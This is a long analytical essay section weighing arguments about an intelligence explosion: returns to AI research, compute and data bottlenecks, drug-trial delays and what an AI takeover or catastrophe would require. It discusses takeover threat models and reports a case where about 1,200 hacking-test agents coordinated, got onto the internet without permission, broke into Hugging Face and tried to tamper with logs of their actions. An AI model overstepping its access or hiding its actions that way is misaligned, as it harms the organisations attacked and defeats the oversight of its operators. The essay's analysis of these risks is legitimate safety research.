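In the growth equation, software efficiency keeps rising without limit even when r is below 1, at 0.5 for example, though each doubling takes longer than the last. People often say that the feedback loop "fizzles out" in this case, which suggests that progress stops. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares returns on self-improvement to *k* in a nuclear reactor, the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to. When *k* is below 1, the neutron level levels off. The growth equation has no such plateau,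 so one would have to come from something else, such as a physical limit.

Yudkowsky's example also shows why passing a threshold doesn't determine how fast growth will be afterward. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose this slowly because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that appear after a delay. If all the neutrons had appeared without a delay and *k* had still been 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

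### Estimates of the returns

The main estimates of r for AI come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). They examined computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and estimates of how quickly algorithms had become more efficient for output. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

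These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval for language models, about 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above the threshold. The other two, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values on both sides of it. Paper counts also miss ideas from other fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume that software improved at a constant pace.

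They also estimated r using OpenAI's staff and computing budget since late 2022. In continuously compounded terms, computing grew at about 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. They gave computing about two thirds of the weight because it takes up roughly that share of research spending. Research effort therefore grew at about 1.15 a year, and dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96.

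This result depends heavily on how fast software is assumed to be improving today. A rate of 1.1 means that efficiency triples each year. Chan and colleagues use an estimate of one doubling every four and a half months, which means that efficiency grows more than sixfold each year. With that figure, the same calculation gives an r of about 1.6, on the other side of the threshold.

Chan and colleagues average the exponents from the paper counts, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, so progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. This assumes that AI has taken over all of the research and that nothing else slows progress.

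The 17-month estimate is less certain than the conclusion that progress would accelerate. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope that their data is good enough to estimate the ratio of the exponents, even though it can't be used to estimate each one reliably. But the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between the exponents. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, reaching a tenfold pace would take about three years. Software would also have to improve nearly a millionfold by then, compared with less than four-hundredfold in the original calculation, so it would be more likely to reach a ceiling first.

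Other errors could bias estimates of r in either direction. Software and computing power improved together, so some apparent software gains may have depended on bigger computers, which would make the estimates too high. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at large scales but relatively small ones at small scales. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, which would make the estimates too low.

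Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation are still below the level an intelligence explosion needs but are probably approaching it. They cite a paper by nine economists, introduced in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), that presents simple models of how AI may accelerate AI research.

### Computing power for experiments

In the basic model, more researchers are always useful, but AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Good researchers can need less of it by choosing experiments carefully and learning more from small ones. It is uncertain how much they can learn this way before they have to try an idea at full scale.

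Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the *elasticity of substitution* between researchers and computing power from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This elasticity is roughly the percentage by which a laboratory increases its computing power per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If it is above 1, researchers can substitute for computing power, and r above 1 is still enough for acceleration. An elasticity below 1 means that scarce computing power eventually limits progress.

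Their first model measures computing power as a simple quantity and gives an elasticity of 2.58. The second measures it by the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true elasticity is zero, extra researchers don't help unless they can also run more large experiments. A software explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

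The two models give different results because each calculation became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest AI models grew so quickly that an experiment at their scale became more expensive. Over the same years, wages took up a shrinking share of research spending. In the first model, this looks like laboratories switching to a cheaper input, while in the second it looks like laboratories paying more for something they can't do without.

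The data aren't good enough to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how laboratories divide their computing power, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and year. In effect, they assumed that the number of large experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second model. The first model has better data, but adding the size of training runs completely changed the result, which should not have happened if that model were correct.

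Better extrapolation would solve the problem in the second model. If AI researchers kept getting better at predicting from small experiments what will work in large ones, they could test more ideas with the same chips. Better algorithms wouldn't solve it, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* also suggested saving compute by removing subtle bugs and stopping unpromising experiments early. They thought progress might become 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how uncertain they were.

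Ho and Whitfill consider a case between the two models, in which extra labour always helps but computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort. If computing power is fixed, this divides every estimate of r by three, so a range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63. With the average exponents from Chan and colleagues, a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would take about 34 years instead of 18 months.

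However, that figure assumes that research starts at today's pace. The arrival of a huge AI workforce might speed up research at once, before any feedback. If it immediately made research ten times as fast, every time in the calculation would be a tenth as long, and the thousandfold gain would take about three and a half years. In Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one standard formula implies that, with a moderately strong bottleneck, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. Davidson quotes Epoch AI's view that there is no good estimate of how strong the bottleneck is.

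In reality, computing power is growing too. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on it is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If computing power triples every year and accounts for two thirds of research effort, and r is 1 before any adjustment for the bottleneck, software efficiency would settle into growing about fivefold a year, but only for as long as companies could keep tripling their computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, more chips would help only if companies didn't use them all to train larger models.

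### When a tenth of the work stays slow

Some tasks may be hard to automate. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, the whole can go at most ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes. Thorstad borrows this argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues.

Thorstad first says that one bottleneck is enough to "slow" growth, but in his summary he says it is enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion. A bottleneck that limits progress to ten times today's pace supports only the first claim, since that pace would still be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition. Such a bottleneck keeps progress from accelerating further, but progress would stop only if nobody could do the remaining task at all or if the task kept taking longer.

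Thorstad's objections are stronger together. Suppose bottlenecks cap research effort at a level that makes progress ten times as fast at first, while ideas keep getting harder to find with β equal to 1, close to the average above. Software efficiency then rises by the same absolute amount each month. Its first doubling takes only two weeks, but a hundredfold gain takes almost four years and a thousandfold gain about 37. Neither objection alone would slow progress this much, because the workforce would keep growing if there were no cap, and the tenfold pace would last if ideas didn't get harder to find.

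A bottleneck also matters less if AI gradually takes over the slow work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in its model if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues regard this as only indirect evidence, because nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

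### Too many researchers at once

Even if AI could do every task, a million researchers might not be able to work usefully on the same problem. The equation allows for duplicated work through λ, but it still implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of engineers joining a robot factory today could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design, install and test improvements, probably several times.

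Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research people or machines can do in parallel, which new technology can raise. Anthropic's agent teams, for instance, coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more computing power at once. If this kind of technology improves as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual conclusion about r still holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves more slowly than technology in general, automation may only raise the growth rate to a new, steady level.

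In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. The estimates of r come from a period when research labour grew slowly enough that coordination probably wasn't the main constraint, so they are weak evidence about a workforce that grows a thousandfold. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

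AI systems that do research can share code and results without years of education, and copies can start with the same knowledge. But identical copies also share their biases. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones, and still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion.

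### Data and training time

AI models have learned mostly from internet text and examples by human experts. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028, and people may be unable to demonstrate skills they lack. Reinforcement learning avoids both limits where a computer can check the answer. That is possible in some AI research, because an AI agent can change a training method and soon see whether it helped.

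Data is harder to get in biology, because finding the answer may require a slow and expensive experiment. A shortage of data might therefore hold back other abilities without stopping the feedback loop in AI research. That would weaken the case for superintelligence, which requires a broad range of abilities, more than the case for rapid progress in software.

The role of data in past progress is also unclear. Ho and Whitfill say an explosion might be less likely if most software improvement has come from better data. But AI can filter data, write new problems and build environments in which other models practise, so a large role for data wouldn't rule out an explosion.

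Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the scenario from Chan and colleagues, software efficiency doubles about every two weeks once progress is ten times as fast as today. Efficiency would then double six or seven times during a three-month training run, so the next model could start from methods about a hundred times as efficient. Long runs would make progress arrive in larger, less frequent jumps. They would also slow progress, because copies of the old model would be doing the research in the meantime.

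Developers could shorten the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one. More efficient training would also let them reach a given level of capability sooner. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence of how far either method can go. But the delay sets a minimum of a few months per model generation, which is compatible with a takeoff lasting several years.

### When the whole economy is part of the loop

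The requirement that r exceed 1 applies to software research on fixed hardware. If AI can also build chips, power stations and robots, the feedback loop extends beyond software and the requirement is weaker.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, examine whether AI that substitutes for human workers could produce explosive economic growth, which they define as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak within a year. In their model, the economy can build AI workers just as it builds machines. If doubling the machines and AI workers doubles output, the extra output can fund further doublings, and any steady technological improvement makes growth accelerate. Even if the economy-wide return to research is only 0.32, growth accelerates as long as each doubling raises output by at least about 60% (an exponent of 0.68).

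Erdil and Besiroglu also consider what happens if AI can only ever automate 90% of tasks. People would move to the remaining tasks, and AI would do the rest in abundance. Total output would rise at least tenfold, or about 32-fold under an assumption about bottlenecks that they consider pessimistic. Spread over ten years, a tenfold rise is about 26% a year, just short of explosive growth, while a 32-fold rise is about 41%. This rise would happen only once, and it would require far more computing power than existed when they wrote. They put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even.

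The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that an economy won't keep getting such returns, and predicts that the return of 0.32 will fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. It adds that increasing returns in one business don't mean increasing returns across the economy. A pizzeria that gets better at making pizza eventually faces customers who would rather have hamburgers, and ideas about pizza may not help with making those. The essay also points out that someone has to want what the machines produce, so spending shifts to whatever remains scarce.

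These are serious objections to a forecast of 30% economic growth, but weaker objections to a forecast of rapid growth in AI capability. AI companies can keep improving their models even if consumers don't want more of other goods. According to the essay itself, an intelligence explosion is coming and will accelerate science and technology. Low economic growth could still slow AI by leaving less money for chips and power.

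Davidson and colleagues combine the technological loop with the economic one. In their simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. The infinity is an artefact of the equations, but the simulation shows how a little automation elsewhere might make up for diminishing returns in software. The result depends on the same uncertain estimates of returns, and on factories and power stations expanding as fast as the model allows.

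### How long returns have to stay above 1

The claim that superhuman AI will exist doesn't require r above 1. Research only has to keep producing some progress until AI passes the best humans, and in the growth equation it does so at any positive r. The claim that this will happen soon requires returns high enough to cover the remaining distance if people, money and AI keep adding research effort at the current rate. Acceleration would bring the date forward but isn't necessary.

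Whether superintelligence can follow quickly without an r above 1 depends on how large an improvement it requires. If it requires a thousandfold gain in software efficiency, takeoff takes about eight years with an r of 0.8 in the example with six-month doublings. With an r of 0.5, it takes longer unless research speeds up greatly at the start or computing power keeps growing. If superintelligence requires a millionfold gain, takeoff lasts three decades even with an r of 0.8. A takeoff within a year or two is harder to achieve without an r above 1, although a large initial speed-up could produce one if the required gain is small.

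Where acceleration is needed, it doesn't have to last forever. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. In the same example, a thousandfold gain would take about four and a half years if r were 1.2 for the first five doublings and 0.8 after that, compared with five years if r stayed at 1. A critic therefore has to argue that returns will fall early or steeply, or that several bottlenecks will hold back research at once.

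Growth without limit doesn't need r above 1 either, since the equation puts no upper limit on capability. It does need research to keep producing improvements forever, which is much less plausible than an r above 1 for a few years. In this model, only the stronger claim that capability would become infinite by some date needs r to stay above 1 permanently, and even Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, reject that claim.

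## Whether superhuman intelligence must be able to solve most problems

The need for experiments limits most other sciences much more than it limits AI research. Kevin Kelly bases his objection to the fifth assumption on this. He words the assumption on The Technium as the claim that an exploding superintelligence could "solve most of our problems". He calls the belief behind it "thinkism", the fallacy that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress.

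In his view, no AI could find out how cells age just by reading everything scientists have published and thinking about it, or design a working fusion reactor in a day from the results of past nuclear experiments. Experiments produce contradictory data, so researchers have to run more, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and researchers then have to check whether the omission matters.

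Kelly also claims that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. This goes too far, because more intelligence can get more out of existing data. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory of gravity, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy without any new observations of Mercury. But his theory became widely accepted only after astronomers tested it during an eclipse in 1919.

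Kelly's conclusion is milder than the word "thinkism" suggests. He expects AI to speed up discovery significantly and denies only that the discoveries will be instant.

### The arrival of superhuman AI and its effects

Superhuman AI is defined by comparison with people. An AI that outperformed every oncologist at every part of oncology would be superhuman in that field even if cancer remained incurable. So even if Kelly is right that intelligence can't solve most problems, that doesn't make superhuman AI less likely or further away. The same is true of superintelligence, except that slow construction of chip factories and power stations could slow AI research.

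In his 2026 essay titled *2023*, the policy writer Dean Ball strongly suspects that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves within a decade, but he doubts many of the supposed effects. He doesn't think that a baby with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle, would grow up to invent all of modern science. He also imagines a dry planet that is about to gain an atmosphere. He argues that even a superintelligence would have to wait fifty years to learn exactly where the planet's rivers will run by then, because no calculation would be faster than the natural process itself.

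Some limits of this kind are provable. *The Power of Intelligence* points out that uncertainty at the scale of atoms, which no measurement can remove, can grow until it makes large-scale motion unpredictable. But Ball's example depends on predicting exactly where the water will collect. Anyone with a map of the planet could predict roughly where, which is often enough to decide where to build a town.

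Kelly's objection matters more for claims about AI's effects on the world. Three such claims often appear together, although each depends on AI having different abilities.

| Claim | How much ability it requires | In which fields | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology will advance very rapidly | Expert level or better, in large numbers | Most of science and engineering | Experiments, factories and permission to use the results |
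| AI could take power over human institutions | Enough to overcome organised human opposition | A few decisive ones, such as strategy, hacking and persuasion | A motive, and access to money, machines or willing people |
| AI could cause a catastrophe | Enough to get past existing defences | Possibly only one | A harmful goal, a malicious user or a serious mistake |

None of these claims requires an AI that can solve most problems. The claim about technology comes closest, because it covers so many fields.

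### A proof and a drug trial

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years. Whether a given field could advance that fast depends on the steps between an idea and a usable result, and mathematics and medicine are near opposite extremes in this respect.

| Step | Mathematical proof | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| Having the idea | Intelligence shortens it greatly | Intelligence shortens it greatly if the data exist |
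| Working out the details | Intelligence shortens it greatly | Designing the molecule gets faster, making it less so |
| Testing | A computer can check every line | Patients take the drug for months or years |
| Acceptance | Other mathematicians can repeat the check | Regulators review the trials and doctors learn to use the drug |

Suppose a proof takes four years to find and a day to check, while a drug takes four years to find and eight to test and approve. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people would find either one in a day and a half. The total time would fall from four years to two and a half days for the proof, but only from twelve years to eight for the drug.

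Rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, is a real example. AI chose both the molecule and its target in the body. According to *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* (2026), an anonymous website, an earlier trial gave the drug to 71 patients for 12 weeks. The final stage of testing began in September 2026 and will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks. A more intelligent designer might have found the molecule sooner, but the treatment in this trial would still take a year.

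The site's count of diseases cured by AI was zero in late November, and regulators had not approved any drug discovered by AI. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *AI is not yet driving drug development*. This is only weak evidence about how good AI is at finding drugs, since even an excellent drug that AI found three years ago would probably still be in trials.

More intelligence can shorten some of the testing by finding more effective drugs. The number of patients needed to show that a drug works falls with the square of its effect, so a drug that is twice as effective needs about a quarter as many. Safety testing is harder to shorten. To be 95% confident that a side effect occurs in fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people without seeing a case.

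The largest gain might come from running fewer trials that fail. Regulators approve only about 12% of the drugs that companies test in people, a share that has hardly changed in decades (Beasley 2026, *AI companies run virtual human drug trials, aim to improve success of human studies*). If AI raised the share to 50%, the same number of candidates would yield about four times as many drugs, even though each trial would take as long as before. Some companies already simulate trials in a month or less. One of them, BioinvestGPT, predicted the failure of a muscular dystrophy drug that its maker expected to be a great success, and was right about five trials out of six. This is promising, but coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in nine.

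Without better selection, extra ideas would only make the queue longer. Pearlman's *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (2026) compares drug development to seven lanes of traffic feeding into one slow toll booth, where a Ferrari gets through no sooner than an old Toyota.

### Whether people and organisations set the pace

In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues generalised this point beyond medicine. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation more than AI's capabilities will. They reject both the view that a superintelligence would simply remove such obstacles and the view that existing institutions are fixed. If clinical trials are the bottleneck, for example, they want to know whether better simulations or different regulation could make trials faster.

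Governments can change some of these limits. Beasley reports that US health regulators announced measures in the autumn of 2026 to speed up drug trials. But change may be slow even where the technology is ready. *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (Teslo, 2026) gives the example of housing, which has become more expensive although people have known for decades how to build it better. Someone from an AI laboratory told Teslo that AI would soon be persuasive enough to overcome political obstacles, since it already beats professional debaters on some tests. Teslo doubts this because winning a debate is easier than getting homeowners to accept a tower block next door, and the homeowners could use persuasive AI too.

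Kapoor and Narayanan had made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), that where mistakes are dangerous, people adopt AI long after its invention. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, not the most cautious. When one company's chatbot began calling itself "MechaHitler", the company withdrew it only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The reply is convincing for products that anyone can start using at home, but less so for drugs, which even the most reckless company can't sell without a regulator's approval.

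A different reply is that some fields, such as software and mathematics, need hardly any physical experiments, so progress there could be extremely fast even if it is much slower in medicine.

This reply doesn't answer the objection to the claim about technology as a whole. Even Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, concede that such delays might keep generally superhuman AI from speeding up technology much. If testing a drug takes eight years, a drug that a superhuman AI discovers on its first day won't reach patients within five. A century of medical progress in five years would require much faster trials as well as much better ideas.

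### Intelligence and techne

Kelly and Ball both assume that a clever mind achieves little without the right tools and knowledge. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) call what such a mind lacks *techne*. They distinguish *intelligence*, an individual's cognitive capacity, from techne, a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. People are hardly more intelligent than they were at the beginning of recorded history, but their techne has improved enormously.

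The microscope illustrates the difference. In The Technium's *Without a theory of intelligence*, Kelly credits it with revealing the microscopic world, which soon led to the germ theory of disease and to ways of avoiding many fatal illnesses. A genius without a microscope would probably not have discovered bacteria. Some techne isn't even in books. Ball's example is the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, whose methods include knowledge that nobody can write down and no single employee has.

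Jebari and Lundborg also observe that people differ more in techne than in intelligence. They infer that if machines overtook people in techne, the transition would probably be prolonged. The reasoning seems to be that a wider range takes longer to cross. According to Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), Nick Bostrom argues that the whole human range of intelligence may be so narrow that AI passes through it quickly. Fodor objects that AI wouldn't necessarily cross a narrow range quickly. The same objection applies to Jebari and Lundborg's inference from a wide range to a long transition.

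If power comes mostly from techne, an AI has to work through tools and institutions that people already control. It needs laboratories, factories, money and permits, and the people who supply them can refuse. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that human organisations could control AI.

That is a good argument against a single machine becoming powerful overnight, but it is weaker once companies have connected AI to their laboratories, factories and bank accounts. An AI can also use whatever practical knowledge people have written down, and it can copy software at once, though not a chip factory. AI systems can form organisations too. Carlsmith (2022) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that human abilities limit a company and human values guide it in ways that would not apply to an organisation made up entirely of machines.

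### What a takeover requires

To win a struggle for power, an AI only has to outperform its opponents. One that could defeat everyone defending a country's computer networks would control those networks even if it could not cure cancer. Carlsmith's argument therefore requires AI to outperform the best humans only at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The AI must also make plans and understand what it would gain from power. Carlsmith says that this standard is lower than superintelligence, and admits that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening.

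Bostrom sets a higher standard. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one of his chapters, lists six "superpowers": improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. An AI has one of these superpowers if it is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. It doesn't have to start with all six, because an AI that excels at AI research might give itself the others.

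Superiority in a few fields is enough for a takeover only if the AI can get everything else it needs elsewhere. An AI that could break into any computer but couldn't repair a power station would depend on people who can. It might pay, deceive or threaten them. The fields in which it is superior must therefore cover every step of the takeover that people won't carry out for it.

Ball thinks there are too many such steps. A takeover requires capital, dealings with unpredictable systems and knowledge that people deliberately hide, and it faces human oversight. He is confident that this combination would defeat even a superintelligence. *what if superintelligence is just weak* replies that AI doesn't have to be omnipotent, only better than people. Felten gave Kelly the same answer, but it is less effective here because an AI that beats the best individuals is superhuman but still has to beat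 governments and companies that can cut off its electricity before it can take over.

The post's stronger argument is that people may give AI much of the capital and access it would need. It describes a future in which AI runs the armed forces, the media and critical infrastructure, perhaps with some human oversight. Ball also expects AI to become deeply embedded in infrastructure and large organisations. In that future, AI would already have what he thinks it would struggle to obtain.

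Large numbers of AI systems could also make up for a lack of superior ability. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that AI systems with human-like skills would threaten civilisation if they sought to disempower people and were about as numerous as we are. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run 2 million to 200 million expert-level copies, which is at most a fortieth of the human population. But the number of copies might grow another hundredfold in only a year or two.

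Delays for experiments and construction could also limit how quickly an AI solves problems. Fodor argues that an AI would need new technology to gain a decisive advantage, and that the necessary prototypes, factories, energy and lawyers would take years or decades to put in place. One commenter replied that self-replicating machines could build a million nuclear missiles within days, using uranium from the sea, but another commenter's figures imply that each bomb would require the uranium from about two cubic kilometres of seawater. Fodor's argument is strong against a takeover within days, but much weaker against one that takes ten years or relies on weapons and networks that already exist.

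*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges that current AI is not yet capable enough for people to lose control of it, though evidence of the relevant abilities is growing. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This was far from a takeover, but it shows that AI can be dangerously good at hacking while still contributing only modestly to medicine.

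People could also use AI to take power. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Automating government could also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be dictator needs. The AI then doesn't need any motive of its own, and its users may already have the money and authority it would otherwise lack.

### What a catastrophe requires

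Sotala argues in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) that causing a catastrophe can require less ability than taking over the world. An AI with a *decisive* strategic advantage could achieve complete world domination, while one with a *major* strategic advantage could cause a global disaster that kills ten million people or more. A major advantage might require only one "crucial capability", such as biological warfare, hacking or social manipulation. How skilled the AI would have to be in that area depends on the defences against it. Even human intelligence can be enough, since anyone who controls a nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

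An AI might also attack before it is likely to win. Sotala argues that if it expects a rival AI to overtake it, a poor chance of winning now may be better than a worse one later. The attack could fail and still kill millions. Killing everyone is much harder, and commenters on *what if superintelligence is just weak* disagree about whether an AI below superintelligence could do it.

The delays that Kelly describes don't always make the world safer. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. The need for experiments slows an attacker too, because making a virus takes laboratory work, but an attacker doesn't have to run clinical trials.

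## How much evidence the remaining assumptions require

The argument that superintelligence will arrive soon after superhuman AI requires several premises to be true together. For example, any limit on intelligence must be far above the human level, and research must keep improving AI until it becomes superintelligent. The argument doesn't require the stronger premises that intelligence is a single quantity or that it can grow forever. Confidence in the conclusion should depend on how plausible it was before considering the evidence, how the premises combine, and how much the evidence supports it.

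### Thorstad's burden of proof

Thorstad argues that the claim that growth will be fast enough for an intelligence explosion is extraordinary and requires extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means that the claim has a low prior probability, the probability someone should give it before considering the specific evidence. He says its defenders must give "many excellent reasons" for it, and that showing such growth is physically possible or offering "a few suggestive considerations" isn't enough. Until they provide those reasons, he thinks it is appropriate to give the claim a low probability.

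He doesn't say how low the prior is, though the amount of evidence required depends on it. Suppose someone starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. An observation that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't multiplies those odds by four, to 4 to 19, or about 17%. Three independent observations of that strength bring the probability to 77%. Someone who starts at 30% passes 60% after one, so two people can agree about every piece of evidence and still reach different conclusions.

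Thorstad finds implausible the strong claim that AI's general intelligence will grow exponentially or faster for a sustained period, through self-improvement, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. For the sake of argument, he grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. He also sets aside weaker claims about economic growth, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously. His argument therefore gives little reason to doubt that superhuman AI will exist, or even that it will exist soon.

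A low prior seems right for the claim as Thorstad states it, because few quantities have grown at a rising percentage rate through many orders of magnitude. But growth by orders of magnitude isn't always extraordinary. The effective computing power behind AI grows about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years. Similar growth in intelligence would be far more surprising, at least on a scale where each tenfold gain is a large difference in ability. The prior should also be higher for more modest claims, such as the claim that a limited series of improvements will reach superintelligence and then stop.

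Other forecasts also need support, including the forecast that AI will level off near the human level. Low credence in an intelligence explosion doesn't make such a plateau likely, since AI might instead improve steadily and reach superintelligence after twenty years.

Thorstad welcomes arguments about existential risk that don't rely on explosive growth, but he points out that they need more evidence for their other premises. If AI improves slowly, rivals can catch up and people can react, so proponents have to explain how AI could still take control. If AI is less powerful, they have to show that it could destroy humanity and not merely cause a financial disaster. And if the danger is distant, they have to explain why people should work on it now instead of leaving it to a better-informed generation.

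### Accelerating and accelerated growth

One reader of a summary of the paper objected that Thorstad conflates a fast takeoff with a slower one in which growth still accelerates. The reader cited Erdil and Besiroglu's economic model, in which growth can become explosive despite strong diminishing returns to innovation.

Thorstad answered that diminishing returns were one of five reasons for doubt, that he had never called them decisive, and that a strong enough argument could overcome them. He said he was writing about a technological singularity, not an economic one, and that most economists were sceptical of the economic kind anyway. He also distinguished *accelerating* growth, whose rate keeps rising, from *accelerated* growth, whose rate has jumped to a higher level.

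The objection is only partly fair. Thorstad's definition specifies how far intelligence must rise but sets no deadline, so it also covers slow versions of accelerating growth. The economic model also concerns world output rather than intelligence, and output could explode without any machine being orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person. Another reader suspected that much of the disagreement came from people using "singularity" to mean either AI that can do most jobs or AI that can overpower everyone. A third proposed an intermediate meaning, an economy that grows more than tenfold in a decade, or about 26% a year.

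Thorstad's answer also has a weakness. It dismisses exponential growth because it doesn't accelerate, but his paper counts sustained exponential growth as part of the hypothesis. And even if he is right about accelerating growth, a single lasting jump in the pace of AI progress could bring superintelligence quickly if it isn't too far away.

### When several premises have to be true

Even if each premise is probably true, the conclusion may be unlikely. If an argument has five independent premises, each with a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. This conjunction problem is a good reason to distrust a long chain of plausible steps.

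However, the premises may not be independent. Suppose there is an even chance that AI research is the kind of work AI does well. If it is, each premise has a 95% chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 45% chance. Each premise still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is now about 40%. The truth of one premise can also make another less likely. If AI reached the human level quickly by using up the easy discoveries, research would be less likely to keep producing gains afterwards.

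More than one route may also lead to the conclusion. If two independent routes each have a 17% chance of succeeding, the chance that both fail is 0.83 × 0.83, or 69%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 31%. In practice the routes share some assumptions. Superintelligence might come from machines that design better machines or from huge numbers of fast copies, but both routes fail if a ban stops the research or if intelligence can't go far above the human level.

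| What the argument looks like | Chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|
| Five independent premises at 70% | 17% |
| Two independent routes of this kind | 31% |
| Two routes that share two of their five premises | 28% |
| One route whose premises depend on a common factor, as above | 40% |
| One route with five weaker premises at 90% | 59% |
| One route with each premise split in two, and 70% for each half | 3% |

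In this example, weakening the premises raises the conclusion's probability more than adding a second route does, so it matters whether an argument needs intelligence to be limitless or only to have a limit far above the human level. The last row shows how a critic can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by splitting premises without raising the probability of each part. Splitting a premise doesn't change its overall probability, so if that is 70%, each half must have a higher one, about 84% if the halves are independent and equally likely.

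*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) lists the conditions required for a catastrophe within weeks of superintelligence. A superintelligent system must exist, and it must either know enough already or learn it quickly. It must then use that knowledge to gain control over the world, become capable of causing a catastrophe, and misuse that ability, all without long delays.

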